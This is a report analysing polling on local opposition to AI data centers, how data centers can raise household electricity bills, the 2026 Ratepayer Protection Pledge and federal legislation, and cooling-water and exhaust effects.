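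It also predates most of the backlash. In November 2025, 40% of respondents supported a data center in their area and 32% opposed one. People who turned against data centers in 2026 may have had different reasons than earlier opponents did.

Their judgments probably depend more on what they have heard than on experience. Axios reports that living near an existing or planned data center had little effect on people's views in an April Pew Research Center poll. So a company with a good record in one town can't assume that people in the next town will know about that record.

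### The reasons people give

In an April 2026 web survey, Gallup asked people to say in their own words why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents mentioned the center's use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, was mentioned by 22%. About a fifth mentioned economic harm, including higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. Of the two commitments in Semafor's report, the environmental one addresses more of these answers.

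Gallup's March telephone survey, which found that 71% opposed a local data center, supports the same conclusion. Opposition was 78% among people who worried about the environment and 52% among those who did not, a gap of 26 points. The gap was only 8 points between people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy (73%) and those who did not (65%). Party may explain some of the environmental gap, because Democrats oppose data centers more strongly and tend to worry more about the environment. Still, nearly two-thirds of people without energy worries opposed a local data center, and a promise about bills gives them little reason to change their minds.

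A June survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute found similar concerns. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that opponents used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" most in their own explanations. The survey also asked everyone how far five factors had influenced their view: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five, so most opponents would still have other concerns if a company resolved one of them.

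Electricity ranks higher in some surveys than in others, partly because pollsters ask about concerns in different ways:

| Survey | What people had to do | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April | Opponents gave reasons in their own words | Resources 50%, quality of life 22%, economic harm about 20% |
| Clark and colleagues, March | Choose the biggest environmental concern | Electricity use over 45%, water use 27%, groundwater contamination 12% |
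| Rainey Center, May | Rank seven policy priorities | First choices: land, water and natural resources 22%, personal data 21%, low electricity prices 20% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, July | Rate six possible effects one at a time | Electricity bills, deals without public input and taxpayer subsidies, all 77% |

People answering an open question usually mention one or two things, often whatever they have heard about recently, and may leave out a concern they would agree with if the pollster named it. The pollster then sorts the answers into categories. Gallup counted energy use as a resource issue and higher bills as an economic one, but some people who complained that data centers use too much electricity were probably thinking of their bills. If all 18% who mentioned energy were thinking of their bills, the share of opponents with economic concerns could be as high as 38%, rather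 than 20%.

In ARI's July poll, between 73% and 77% of respondents were concerned about each of the six items listed, a range too narrow to rank the items with much confidence. Respondents rated each item separately, so they could say that everything concerned them. Two items were almost the same complaint about public input. The share who were "very concerned" varied more, from 53% for electricity bills to 42% for noise. The list did not include AI itself, so the poll could not show how many people objected to it.

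Making people choose one item gives a clearer ranking, but the ranking depends on how the pollster divides the options. The Rainey Center combined land, water and natural resources into one option, which ranked just ahead of electricity prices. Clark and colleagues listed water use and groundwater contamination separately. Together, these drew 39%, much closer to the figure for electricity use than either was alone. Clark and colleagues also asked only about environmental concerns, so people who chose electricity may have been thinking of emissions as well as bills. Electricity prices came first in another survey, which asked for the main drawback of data centers in general, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*.

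It is therefore hard to say whether bills or water matter more, but both clearly matter to many people. A company that addressed only one would leave a large share of opponents unsatisfied.

### Whether the real objection is to AI

Some researchers think complaints about water and bills partly express a wider unease about AI. In August 2026, the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults whether they supported building more data centers in America for various purposes. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that 42% supported building them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 24% were against. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against. ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers, sponsored the poll with Public First. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, concluded that developers face more than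 "ordinary local resistance to a large building".

The National Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to its October monitor, people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. The AI Policy Institute's June poll fits this view, since rules for AI systems reduced opposition to local data centers without addressing bills or water.

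*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people oppose data centers mainly because they dislike and distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then adopt specific complaints. One piece of evidence is that data centers now have less support than coal plants, which do much more physical harm to people nearby. On this view, even a company that met every practical objection would win over few people.

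But the comparison with coal plants shows only that opinion does not match the actual harm. People who have read that a data center will drain their wells may oppose it for that reason, even if the claim is wrong. The blogger Andy Masley holds roughly this view. He thinks the backlash comes mostly from years of news coverage of local harms, some of it misleading, though he admits that this conclusion would be convenient for him and that he could be wrong.

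The open-ended answers in Gallup's poll support Masley's view. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 14% of opponents mentioned a dislike or distrust of AI and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers, so at most about a quarter gave either reason. The LessWrong essay argues that people don't know why they are opposed. That may be true of some opponents, but then their answers aren't evidence for the essay's explanation either.

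Masley also points out that people don't object to other buildings that technology companies put up. People who wanted to limit Amazon's power could oppose its warehouses, yet warehouses are popular. In the Harvard/MIT poll, e-commerce warehouses scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), while data centers scored 0.51. One reason may be that a nearby warehouse speeds up deliveries, whereas living near a data center doesn't improve the service people get. Masley similarly suggests that AI data centers may poll worse than ordinary ones because people correctly assume that the AI ones are much larger.

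*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Views of AI barely changed over the same period. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both surveys, about two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

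The 12-point rise therefore did not come from people becoming gloomier about AI in general. It could have come from local concerns, such as bills and water, or from people hearing more about data centers.

AI may still contribute to the opposition. People who already disliked AI may have started to associate it with data centers as more of them appeared in the news and near their homes. In that case, opposition would rise while views of AI stayed the same. The LessWrong essay gives a similar explanation, that a data center gives people something physical to act against. Annenberg's question about AI's effect on the country also would not measure a loss of trust in the companies that build data centers.

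Annenberg's comparison of AI users with nonusers is a better test of whether dislike of AI is the main cause of opposition. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But heavy users were almost as likely as nonusers to oppose a data center (60% compared with 64%), which suggests that dislike of AI is not the main cause.

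The sample included only about 280 nonusers and 450 heavy users, so the margin of error on that 4-point difference is at least 7 points, and the true difference could be larger. Age may also hide some of the difference, because adults under 30 were the most opposed to data centers, at 70%, and would raise opposition among heavy users if they use AI more than older people do.

Concern about AI probably explains some of the opposition, but not most of it. Commitments on utility bills and the local environment could therefore persuade many opponents, if they trust companies to keep them.

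### Whether people believe the companies

Americans have a better opinion of individual technology companies than of the industry's power. Masley cites polling in which only 5% strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. But 52% said big technology companies were a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In ARI's July poll, 80% agreed that large technology companies have too much power over communities in data center negotiations. People tend to agree with the statements in agree-or-disagree questions, but 80% is still high.

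These results are compatible because people can like Google's search engine without believing what Google tells their county about its water use. Masley's figures are good evidence against the idea that people oppose data centers to punish the companies, but weaker evidence that people would trust the companies' commitments.

On 2 June 2026, the center-left think tank Third Way held an online focus group of 100 swing voters with Impact Research. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that participants saw data centers as inevitable but undesirable and did not trust companies or the government to protect them. One complained that large companies get tax breaks "and then do not follow through with the jobs". Most also found congressional testimony by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, unpersuasive. "He's the CEO of Chat, he's selling his own medicine," one participant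 said.

Sagatelova and Becker say most participants were open to new data centers if they believed their communities would actually receive the promised benefits. But they report that a slight majority opposed building them even if companies did it "the right way". Some of those opponents may have doubted that companies would ever do so, and others may have objected to data centers no matter how companies ran them. A company could hope to persuade only the first group by proving that it keeps its promises.

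The report's broadest conclusion is that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. The focus group only partly supports this. Third Way showed participants an exchange in which Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data center, promised 2,000 permanent jobs, and the commentator Tucker Carlson asked whether those jobs would justify AI's effect on other American workers. Carlson's question was largely about AI, and participants overwhelmingly sided with him, including many who called themselves Democrats or liberals. The clip may also have encouraged them to distrust developers' promises. Sagatelova and Becker caution that the results do not represent the whole population.

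The LessWrong essay quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who noticed a similar reaction in her own conversations. When she discussed closed-loop cooling, tax payments or new jobs, people replied, "I don't believe them." She began to wonder whether the technical details of a deal mattered much. Her account and Third Way's help explain how people reason, but neither measures how common this distrust is.

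Groundwork Collaborative and Data for Progress, two progressive groups, published a larger survey two weeks after technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Of the 1,149 people they polled, 60% blamed large electricity users such as AI data centers for higher household bills, and 63% blamed the profits of utilities and their investors, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows Most in US Know Corporate Greed Is to Blame*. Nearly two-thirds thought new AI data centers would raise their own energy costs.

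Groundwork Collaborative's *As Trump’s War Drives Up Energy Prices* concludes that Americans "reject this reliance on corporations to do the right thing". Its main evidence is that 60% preferred the public sector to take the lead on energy. But this question was about who should provide power, and people could want public power while still believing Google will pay for its own transmission lines. The wording also favored the public sector, because it said public providers collect no profits and can pass on savings. The survey is good evidence that people blame companies for high bills, but it does not directly measure whether they believed the pledge.

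In May, more than two months after the pledge was signed, only 9% of voters in the Rainey Center's poll said they had heard about it. Its small effect on public opinion may therefore be due as much to people not knowing about it as to distrust. Companies could publicize the pledge, but that would also draw attention to the fact that it is voluntary.

### Why a legal duty should count for more

The Rainey Center found that most voters want Congress to make the pledge binding, which is the most direct evidence on whether people see a promise and a law as equivalent. But the question measured voters' preference between the two, so it does not show how many of those voters would support a data center, or stop supporting a moratorium, once the law passed.

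There is still good reason to expect a legal duty to change more minds than a voluntary commitment. A voluntary commitment depends on the company's reputation, which is weakest among the people the company most needs to persuade. Someone who distrusts a company can still believe it will pay its grid costs if a regulator can fine it or cut off its power for refusing. A legal duty also covers developers that never made a promise.

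A law will only reassure people who trust the government to enforce it, and Third Way's participants distrusted government as well as companies. Conditions imposed by a governor or state agency may be more convincing than federal ones. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,428 people chose between pairs of politicians and institutions to protect their communities from data centers. Governors were chosen in 66% of their pairings, compared with 48% for Democrats in Congress and 44% for the Trump administration. The interviews took place in January and February, before Texas and New York announced their new restrictions, and the survey did not compare governors with companies.

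Communities can also negotiate their own legal guarantees through a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local hiring or payments to the town. In the Rainey Center's poll, 66% supported requiring developers to sign one before construction begins. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* recommends that these agreements be legally binding and include measurable figures for jobs and tax revenue. Residents can then check whether the company has kept its promises and take action if it hasn't.

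*Powering Progress*, from the environmental research group World Resources Institute, warns that some communities will not welcome a very large data center under any agreement. The National Security Institute's June survey gives an idea of how many people feel this way. It asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of them, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, said it would take more than $1 million.

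The median shows that many opponents want much more than the commitments in Semafor's poll would give them, although some people may have named an enormous sum as a protest and others may have asked for more than they would accept. At best, a company that pays its own electricity costs leaves its neighbors' bills unchanged. A legal requirement would make that outcome more certain but no more generous, so it should matter most to people who would accept a data center on those terms but doubt that the company will honor them.

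## Whether companies can keep their electricity costs off household bills

A company can pay its data center's entire electricity bill and still raise other customers' bills. The bill covers the power the data center uses and some share of the cost of the lines that carry it. It may not cover everything the utility built for the data center, or the higher price other customers pay when a very large new buyer needs power.

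### How a data center raises other people's bills

Utilities mostly recover their costs from customers as a group. When a utility builds a power line or plant, it asks the state commission to let it collect the cost, plus a profit, through electricity rates over several decades. If the commission spreads the cost of serving a data center across all customers, households pay part of it.

New lines and substations are the most visible expense. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) distinguishes embedded costs, a customer's share of the cost of the existing grid, from incremental costs, the cost of equipment the utility would not need without the data center. The cost of a line that runs only to the data center is clearly incremental. But the utility may also have to strengthen lines many miles away, and those upgrades often help other customers. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory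 Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, issued an order on large customers in PJM, the country's largest grid. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states objected that the order left open who pays for these wider upgrades.

The data center also needs power plants. In states where utilities own their plants, the commission can add the cost of a new one to everyone's rates. In PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., customers pay most of the cost through a market instead. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available at peak demand. The most expensive offer PJM needs to accept sets the price for every plant selected. When data centers add to demand, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, so all customers pay a higher capacity price, even for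 plants that have been running for decades.

A data center may close, shrink or never open after the utility has built for it. In December 2025 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, opened an inquiry into seven companies' effect on electricity bills. They warned that customers would be left paying the costs if the AI boom collapsed, according to Heatmap's *Top Senate Democrats Open Probe Into Data Centers’ Effect on Power Prices*.

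A new data center can also lower other customers' bills. Much of what a utility spends on its grid stays the same however much power people use, so a large new customer who pays a share of it leaves less for everyone else to pay. Their bills fall only if this saving is larger than any costs the data center adds to them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a utility builds a $300 million power line for a new data center, which accounts for 500 of the utility's 5,000 megawatts of peak demand. If the utility divides the cost among customers in proportion to peak demand, the data center pays 10%, or $30 million, and everyone else pays $270 million for a line they did not need.

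Suppose too that the extra demand raises the capacity price by $100 per megawatt-day, meaning that a megawatt of capacity costs $100 more for each day of the year. The other customers need 4,500 megawatts, so their extra cost is

4,500 × $100 × 365 ≈ $164 million a year.

The data center also pays the higher price, about $18 million a year for its own 500 megawatts, but this doesn't lower other customers' bills. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $110 more a year.

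The other customers pay for the line slowly, through their rates. Spread over 30 years, $270 million comes to $9 million a year, leaving out interest and the utility's profit. If the existing grid costs $400 million a year to pay off and maintain, the data center's 10% share saves the other customers $40 million a year.

"Paying its own way" could describe any of these arrangements:

| What the data center does | Line | Capacity | Existing grid | Change for other customers, per year |
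|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same rates as everyone else | +$9 million | +$164 million | −$40 million | +$133 million |
| Also pays for the whole line | 0 | +$164 million | −$40 million | +$124 million |
| Also adds enough new supply to keep the capacity price from rising | 0 | 0 | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| Supplies itself and never connects to the grid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a company that pays for its line removes only about 7% of the increase. That share would be higher if the line cost more, or if the area had spare power and the capacity price hardly moved. But a promise to pay for infrastructure is much narrower than a promise that nobody else's bill will go up, and people answering Semafor's poll could have had either in mind.

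### What has happened to prices so far

The $100 increase in the example is small compared with PJM's recent increases. For most of its region, PJM's capacity price rose by $241, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the year after. It then reached $329.17, the maximum under a temporary cap. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centers accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers paid for capacity in the year from June 2025. That estimate includes data centers that PJM expected but that had not yet opened, because the auction buys capacity for forecast demand. Customers can therefore pay more because of planned data centers, even if they are never built.

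Prices kept rising in 2026. Reason reports that PJM partly blamed a 76% price increase in the first quarter on "issues associated with data center load", without saying how much of the increase they caused. PJM runs wholesale markets, so household bills did not necessarily rise by 76%. Bills also include local delivery and other charges, and many utilities buy part of their power in advance at fixed prices. Cold weather and fuel prices can also affect electricity prices in a single winter quarter.

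Comparisons between states are less alarming. According to Reason, the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, reviewed state electricity prices and found only a weak link between data centers and fast-rising prices, one that was not statistically significant. The data cannot distinguish this relationship from chance, but that does not show that data centers have no effect, particularly with only 50 states to compare.

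State comparisons also miss much of the effect of capacity prices, because a data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania too. If bills rise in all four states, comparing them will show little connection between a state's own data centers and its prices, even if data centers caused the whole increase.

*Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser and colleagues, 2025), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, found that prices from 2019 to 2024 tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. This fits the idea that new customers help pay for the existing grid. But growth becomes expensive once a grid runs out of spare plants and lines and has to build more. The study period ended before the large increases in PJM's capacity price, and Wiser and colleagues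 caution that the pattern may not last.

The evidence from PJM is the best guide to what happens when demand grows faster than supply, which more of the country could face if companies build what they have planned. But it doesn't apply everywhere, because a data center in a region with spare capacity may well lower its neighbors' bills.

Regulators can also change how customers share the costs. An Oregon power company raised data centers' bills by 30% and cut residential bills by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. The change shows that a state can charge data centers considerably more without stopping construction, but households may barely notice the benefit, since 1.3% of a $150 monthly bill is about $2.

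### Large-load tariffs

The usual remedy is a large-load tariff, a special rate and contract for very large customers. Typically, the customer must make a minimum payment that covers most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less, and pay an exit fee if it leaves early. It usually also posts collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, to protect the utility if the customer cannot pay.

Ohio's utility commission approved one of the best-known tariffs in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. If the data center in the example reserved 500 megawatts but used only 200, it would still pay for 425. This protects other customers and discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may never build.

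Many states were adopting such tariffs by 2026. When the House passed a bill on the subject in September, the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

These tariffs still leave some costs with other customers, because a contract can end long before the equipment is paid off. If the data center in the example paid $10 million a year for its line and left when a 12-year contract ended, $180 million would remain unpaid. Exit fees and collateral can cover that, but only if the commission sets them high enough. Collateral matters most if the developer is a small company that could go bankrupt.

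A tariff also does little about capacity prices. The Ohio commission can decide what AEP Ohio charges a data center in Ohio, but it cannot make a data center in Virginia compensate Ohio households for a higher price across PJM. States can solve this problem only by acting together through the grid operator or FERC, or by getting data centers to add supply.

### Companies that bring their own power

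If a data center adds as much new supply as it uses, the capacity price need not rise. A company that contracts with an existing nuclear plant secures power for itself but adds none to the grid, so the plant's former customers have to find power elsewhere.

The new supply also has to arrive when the data center does. The median power project that opened in 2025 had asked to connect more than five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley figures in Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy* (2026). The same article reports that the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which supplied the grid until 2019, might not deliver its full output until 2031 because of limits on the network. A company can keep its promise to pay for a new plant and still raise other people's bills for several years before the plant opens.

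A quicker approach is to use less power at the peak. If the data center in the example could shut down or switch to batteries during the few hours when demand is highest, the utility would need to plan for a peak of only 4,500 megawatts. A company can pause the training of an AI model more easily than a chatbot that people are using. Backup generators would let a data center keep running, but they would add to air pollution nearby.

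Other companies may avoid the grid altogether. Ohio and New Hampshire already allow this, and Senator Tom Cotton's bill would make it easier. Reason cites a report in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says large data centers can operate this way at "zero cost to taxpayers and ratepayers".

That is roughly correct for lines and capacity, because a data center that never connects needs neither from the utility. But it also doesn't help other customers pay for the existing grid, and in the example that help would have been worth $40 million a year. Most off-grid data centers would also still need fuel. If many of them burn natural gas, they could raise its price, which would make heating and electricity from the grid's gas plants more expensive.

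Most data centers that generate their own power may eventually connect to the grid. Goldman Sachs expects 25% of data centers to use on-site power by 2030, according to Freedom Bunker. The same article quotes Ryan McEntush of the venture capital firm a16z, who wrote in October that every site McEntush knew of was intended to connect to the grid. On-site plants may mostly be a way to open sooner. Households would then face the usual questions about paying for lines and capacity a few years later, although a data center that kept its plant running would need less from the grid.

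### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, executives of seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge with President Trump, according to Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* reports that, by the White House's count, hundreds of utilities and dozens of data center operators had also joined by September.

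On paper, the pledge addresses the cost of new lines, the need for new power plants and the costs a company might leave behind if it closes a data center early. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies agree to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers, and pay its full cost
- pay for all the delivery infrastructure their data centers require, including upgrades to the wider network
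- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power
- hire and train local workers
- offer their backup generators to the grid during shortages, when possible.

If every company did all of this on time, other customers would be in the situation shown in the third row of the table, and their bills could fall. But the pledge sets no deadline for the new supply, so a data center could draw on the grid for years before its power plant opens. It also doesn't assign anyone to check whether that supply is additional or whether a company has paid for every upgrade. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy market experts doubted from the first day that the pledge would protect households.

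The promise to negotiate separate rates may be the most useful part of the pledge, because it can lead to binding contracts. Once a company signs a contract with a utility and the state commission approves it, the utility can enforce the terms, whatever happens to the pledge. How well households are protected then depends on the terms each utility negotiates, and a utility eager to win a large customer may not press hard.

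The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says that companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. No company can deliver this alone. A company can control what it pays and what it builds, but the capacity price also depends on its competitors, including developers that never signed the pledge.

By late summer, some Republicans wanted more than a pledge. Everett (2026), in *Britt*, reported on 4 September that Senator Katie Britt of Alabama said Congress should turn the pledge into law. Republican candidates were then struggling to respond to voters' anger about AI's power use.

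### A bill that only made states consider the question

The first attempt to pass a law was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced in June 2026. It set out a standard under which new data centers would pay the full incremental cost of the infrastructure they needed, post financial assurances before construction, and cover any remaining costs if they canceled. The standard applied to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

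Saunders (2026) explains in *AIPolitics 29* that state regulators would have had one year to begin considering this standard and two years to finish, and would have had to give a written answer even if they rejected it. Saunders sees some value in this, because a formal proceeding gives residents a place to challenge a utility's figures. But the bill exempted utilities in states that had already held such a proceeding, even if the state had rejected the standard. It would therefore have had the least effect in many of the states with the most data centers, where regulators had already taken up the issue.

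The industry's support weakened as the bill changed. Google and Microsoft had backed it when it covered any large electricity user, but a House committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the data center lobby then objected to the late changes. So part of the industry disliked a bill that singled out data centers, even though it let every state refuse.

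The House passed the bill almost unanimously, but it failed in the Senate on 30 September, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Tom's Hardware reports that most opponents were Democrats who considered it too weak, and that only four Democrats voted for it. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico had called it "basically a voluntary structure", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs*.

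Some Democrats had bills of their own. The Power for the People Act, sponsored by Representative Paul Tonko of New York, would have required FERC to write a rule making data centers pay for the local transmission upgrades they need. It would also have given data centers that bring new generation and batteries priority in connecting to the grid, according to a fact sheet from his office. This second provision deals with capacity prices more directly than the Ratepayer Protection Act did.

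When Semafor published its poll two weeks after the Senate vote, federal law still didn't require data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they caused. People who heard that companies would commit to paying could rely only on state rules and the companies' promises.

### The law that Congress passed in December

Binding rules came in a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which mainly speeds up federal permits for energy projects. Heinrich and three other senators from both parties had negotiated it. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to open debate, according to Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*, and passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against,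 according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Trump signed it two days later.

The law bars utilities from charging other retail customers for the incremental cost of serving a new data center. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) reports that utilities must also get financial assurances or contributions before they build, and that they can keep collecting from a data center that leaves before it has covered its costs. The September draft applied these protections only to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but a November rewrite extended them to all sizes, according to Freedom Bunker.

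This is much stronger than the Ratepayer Protection Act, because states cannot decline it. States can also go further by charging data centers more than it costs to serve them and using the surplus to lower other bills, or by refusing service unless a data center secures new power generation. In the example, a state could use these powers to move from the first row of the table to the third.

The law also changes how FERC lets utilities price transmission. Under a 1994 policy, a utility could charge a large customer for its share of the existing grid or for the upgrades it caused, whichever was higher, but not both. The data center in the example would have paid its ordinary share of the grid, because that was more than the cost of its line, and other customers would have paid the remaining $9 million a year for the line. Under the new law, FERC must consider both costs, and the extra money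 reduces what utilities collect from everyone else. Data centers that agree to be cut off at busy times will pay less, though the law does not set the discount, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimated that data centers would pay $55 billion under the transmission rules, $35 billion more than under the old policy. They wrote the report for the consulting firm Grid Strategies, with support from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports that these sums cover ten years, so the difference is $3.5 billion a year. Households use a little under 40% of the country's electricity. If they received that share of the savings, each of roughly 130 million households would save about $10 a year. Savings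 should be larger in states with many new data centers, and this estimate leaves out the costs of power plants and local lines.

Two academics expected even less from the bill. In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, Cha and Kircher (2026) told congressional staff that it would speed up data center construction against voters' wishes and do little or nothing for affordability. The bill could push prices in either direction. Faster permits should help companies build power plants and transmission lines, which would lower prices, but if they also bring more data centers, the added demand would push prices up.

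How well the law protects households will depend heavily on how regulators define an incremental cost. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026) describes incremental costs as those the utility would have avoided if it had never agreed to serve the data center. If a utility has to replace a worn-out transformer anyway but buys a larger one because a data center is coming, only the difference in price is incremental. The utility will usually make the first estimate because it knows most about its own equipment, and a utility that wants the data center as a customer has some reason to make that estimate low.

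Increases in capacity prices are even harder to keep off household bills. One data center may raise the price across PJM only slightly, so a regulator who examines it alone may find almost no cost to recover, even though fifty together could raise the price a great deal. Even if a commission counted that increase as incremental, it could protect only customers in its own state, and most of the people paying more would live elsewhere. A state can reduce the problem by requiring new generation, but its households will still pay for demand from neighboring states that don't require it.

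The retail protections also apply only to data centers that connect on or after 3 December 2026. They do not cover the more than 3,000 that Pew counted in operation in February, including those that contributed to PJM's price increases. Agreements that states had already approved generally stay in force. Most planned data centers should be covered, which matters more for a moratorium because a moratorium also affects only new construction.

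The law requires much of what companies had pledged about power lines and early exits, so Britt got a good part of what she wanted. The promise to bring new power supply remains voluntary unless a state requires it. FERC must propose its new transmission rule by 3 March 2027 and has up to a year after that to finish it. State legislatures that take up moratoriums in early 2027 will do so with a federal ban on shifting costs already in force, but before most utilities have shown how they will calculate those costs.

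## What companies can do about water, air pollution and noise

The second commitment in Semafor's poll, to reduce a data center's local environmental effects, is harder to define than a promise to pay for electricity. It could cover water, exhaust, noise or land, and a company that improves one of these can make another worse.

### How cooling uses water

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Evaporating water removes heat with little energy. Each liter that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that removed all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 liters of water for every kilowatt-hour it used. The evaporated water does not return to the local river or aquifer.

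Dry cooling instead blows air over the equipment or over pipes of warm liquid, as a car radiator does. It needs almost no water but uses more electricity. Google estimates that water cooling can use about 10% less energy than air cooling in many places. At that rate, a data center that draws 100 megawatts with water cooling would draw about 111 with air cooling. The extra 11 megawatts is about what 9,000 homes use on average. The difference is largest on hot afternoons, when many grids are near their peak, so saving water can add to the demand that raises other people's bills.

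The "closed-loop" cooling systems that both Abbott and Shapiro have called for can still consume water, depending on how heat is removed from the recirculating liquid. Cooling towers remove it by evaporating water, while dry coolers evaporate almost none. A town would therefore learn more from a limit in gallons than from the term "closed-loop."

Companies' choices greatly affect how much water their data centers use. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, Amazon's data centers used 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and Google's used 1.15. Amazon cools with air 90% of the time and now lets its equipment run warmer. For a data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts, Amazon's rate comes to about 28 million gallons a year and Google's to about 266 million. These are company averages, and some of the gap may come from differences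 in climate.

### Why a small national share can strain one watershed

A single data center can take a lot of water from the river or aquifer that supplies a town, even though Google says American data centers together use less than 1% as much water as Americans put on their lawns. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 1.1 billion gallons in 2021, according to Trellis, a publication on corporate sustainability. Council Bluffs is on the Missouri River, which can supply that much far more easily than a desert spring could.

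Efficiency alone has not stopped water use from growing. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's data centers are becoming more efficient but its AI infrastructure is growing even faster. The company's water consumption rose 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons, according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* in the newsletter The Heart of Tech.

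Google has promised that by 2030 it will replenish more water than it consumes, through projects such as restoring wetlands or fixing leaky pipes. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says its projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. A data center's neighbors benefit only if the project is in their own watershed, so a company can meet a global target while a local aquifer keeps falling.

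Google's promise about new sites is more useful to a town. The company says it will use air cooling or recycled water where a water source is at high risk. In June 2026 it broke ground on an air-cooled data center in Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But Google says 13% of the fresh water it withdrew in 2025 came from sources it did not rate as low or medium risk. Some of that water may go to older sites, which the promise does not cover.

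### Gas turbines and backup generators

A company that generates its own power can avoid many of the grid costs that would otherwise raise household bills. But if it burns natural gas on site, it releases exhaust near the data center's neighbors.

Gas turbines and engines run so hot that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The exhaust also contains carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and carbon dioxide. Operators can remove most of the nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst, but this does not remove carbon dioxide.

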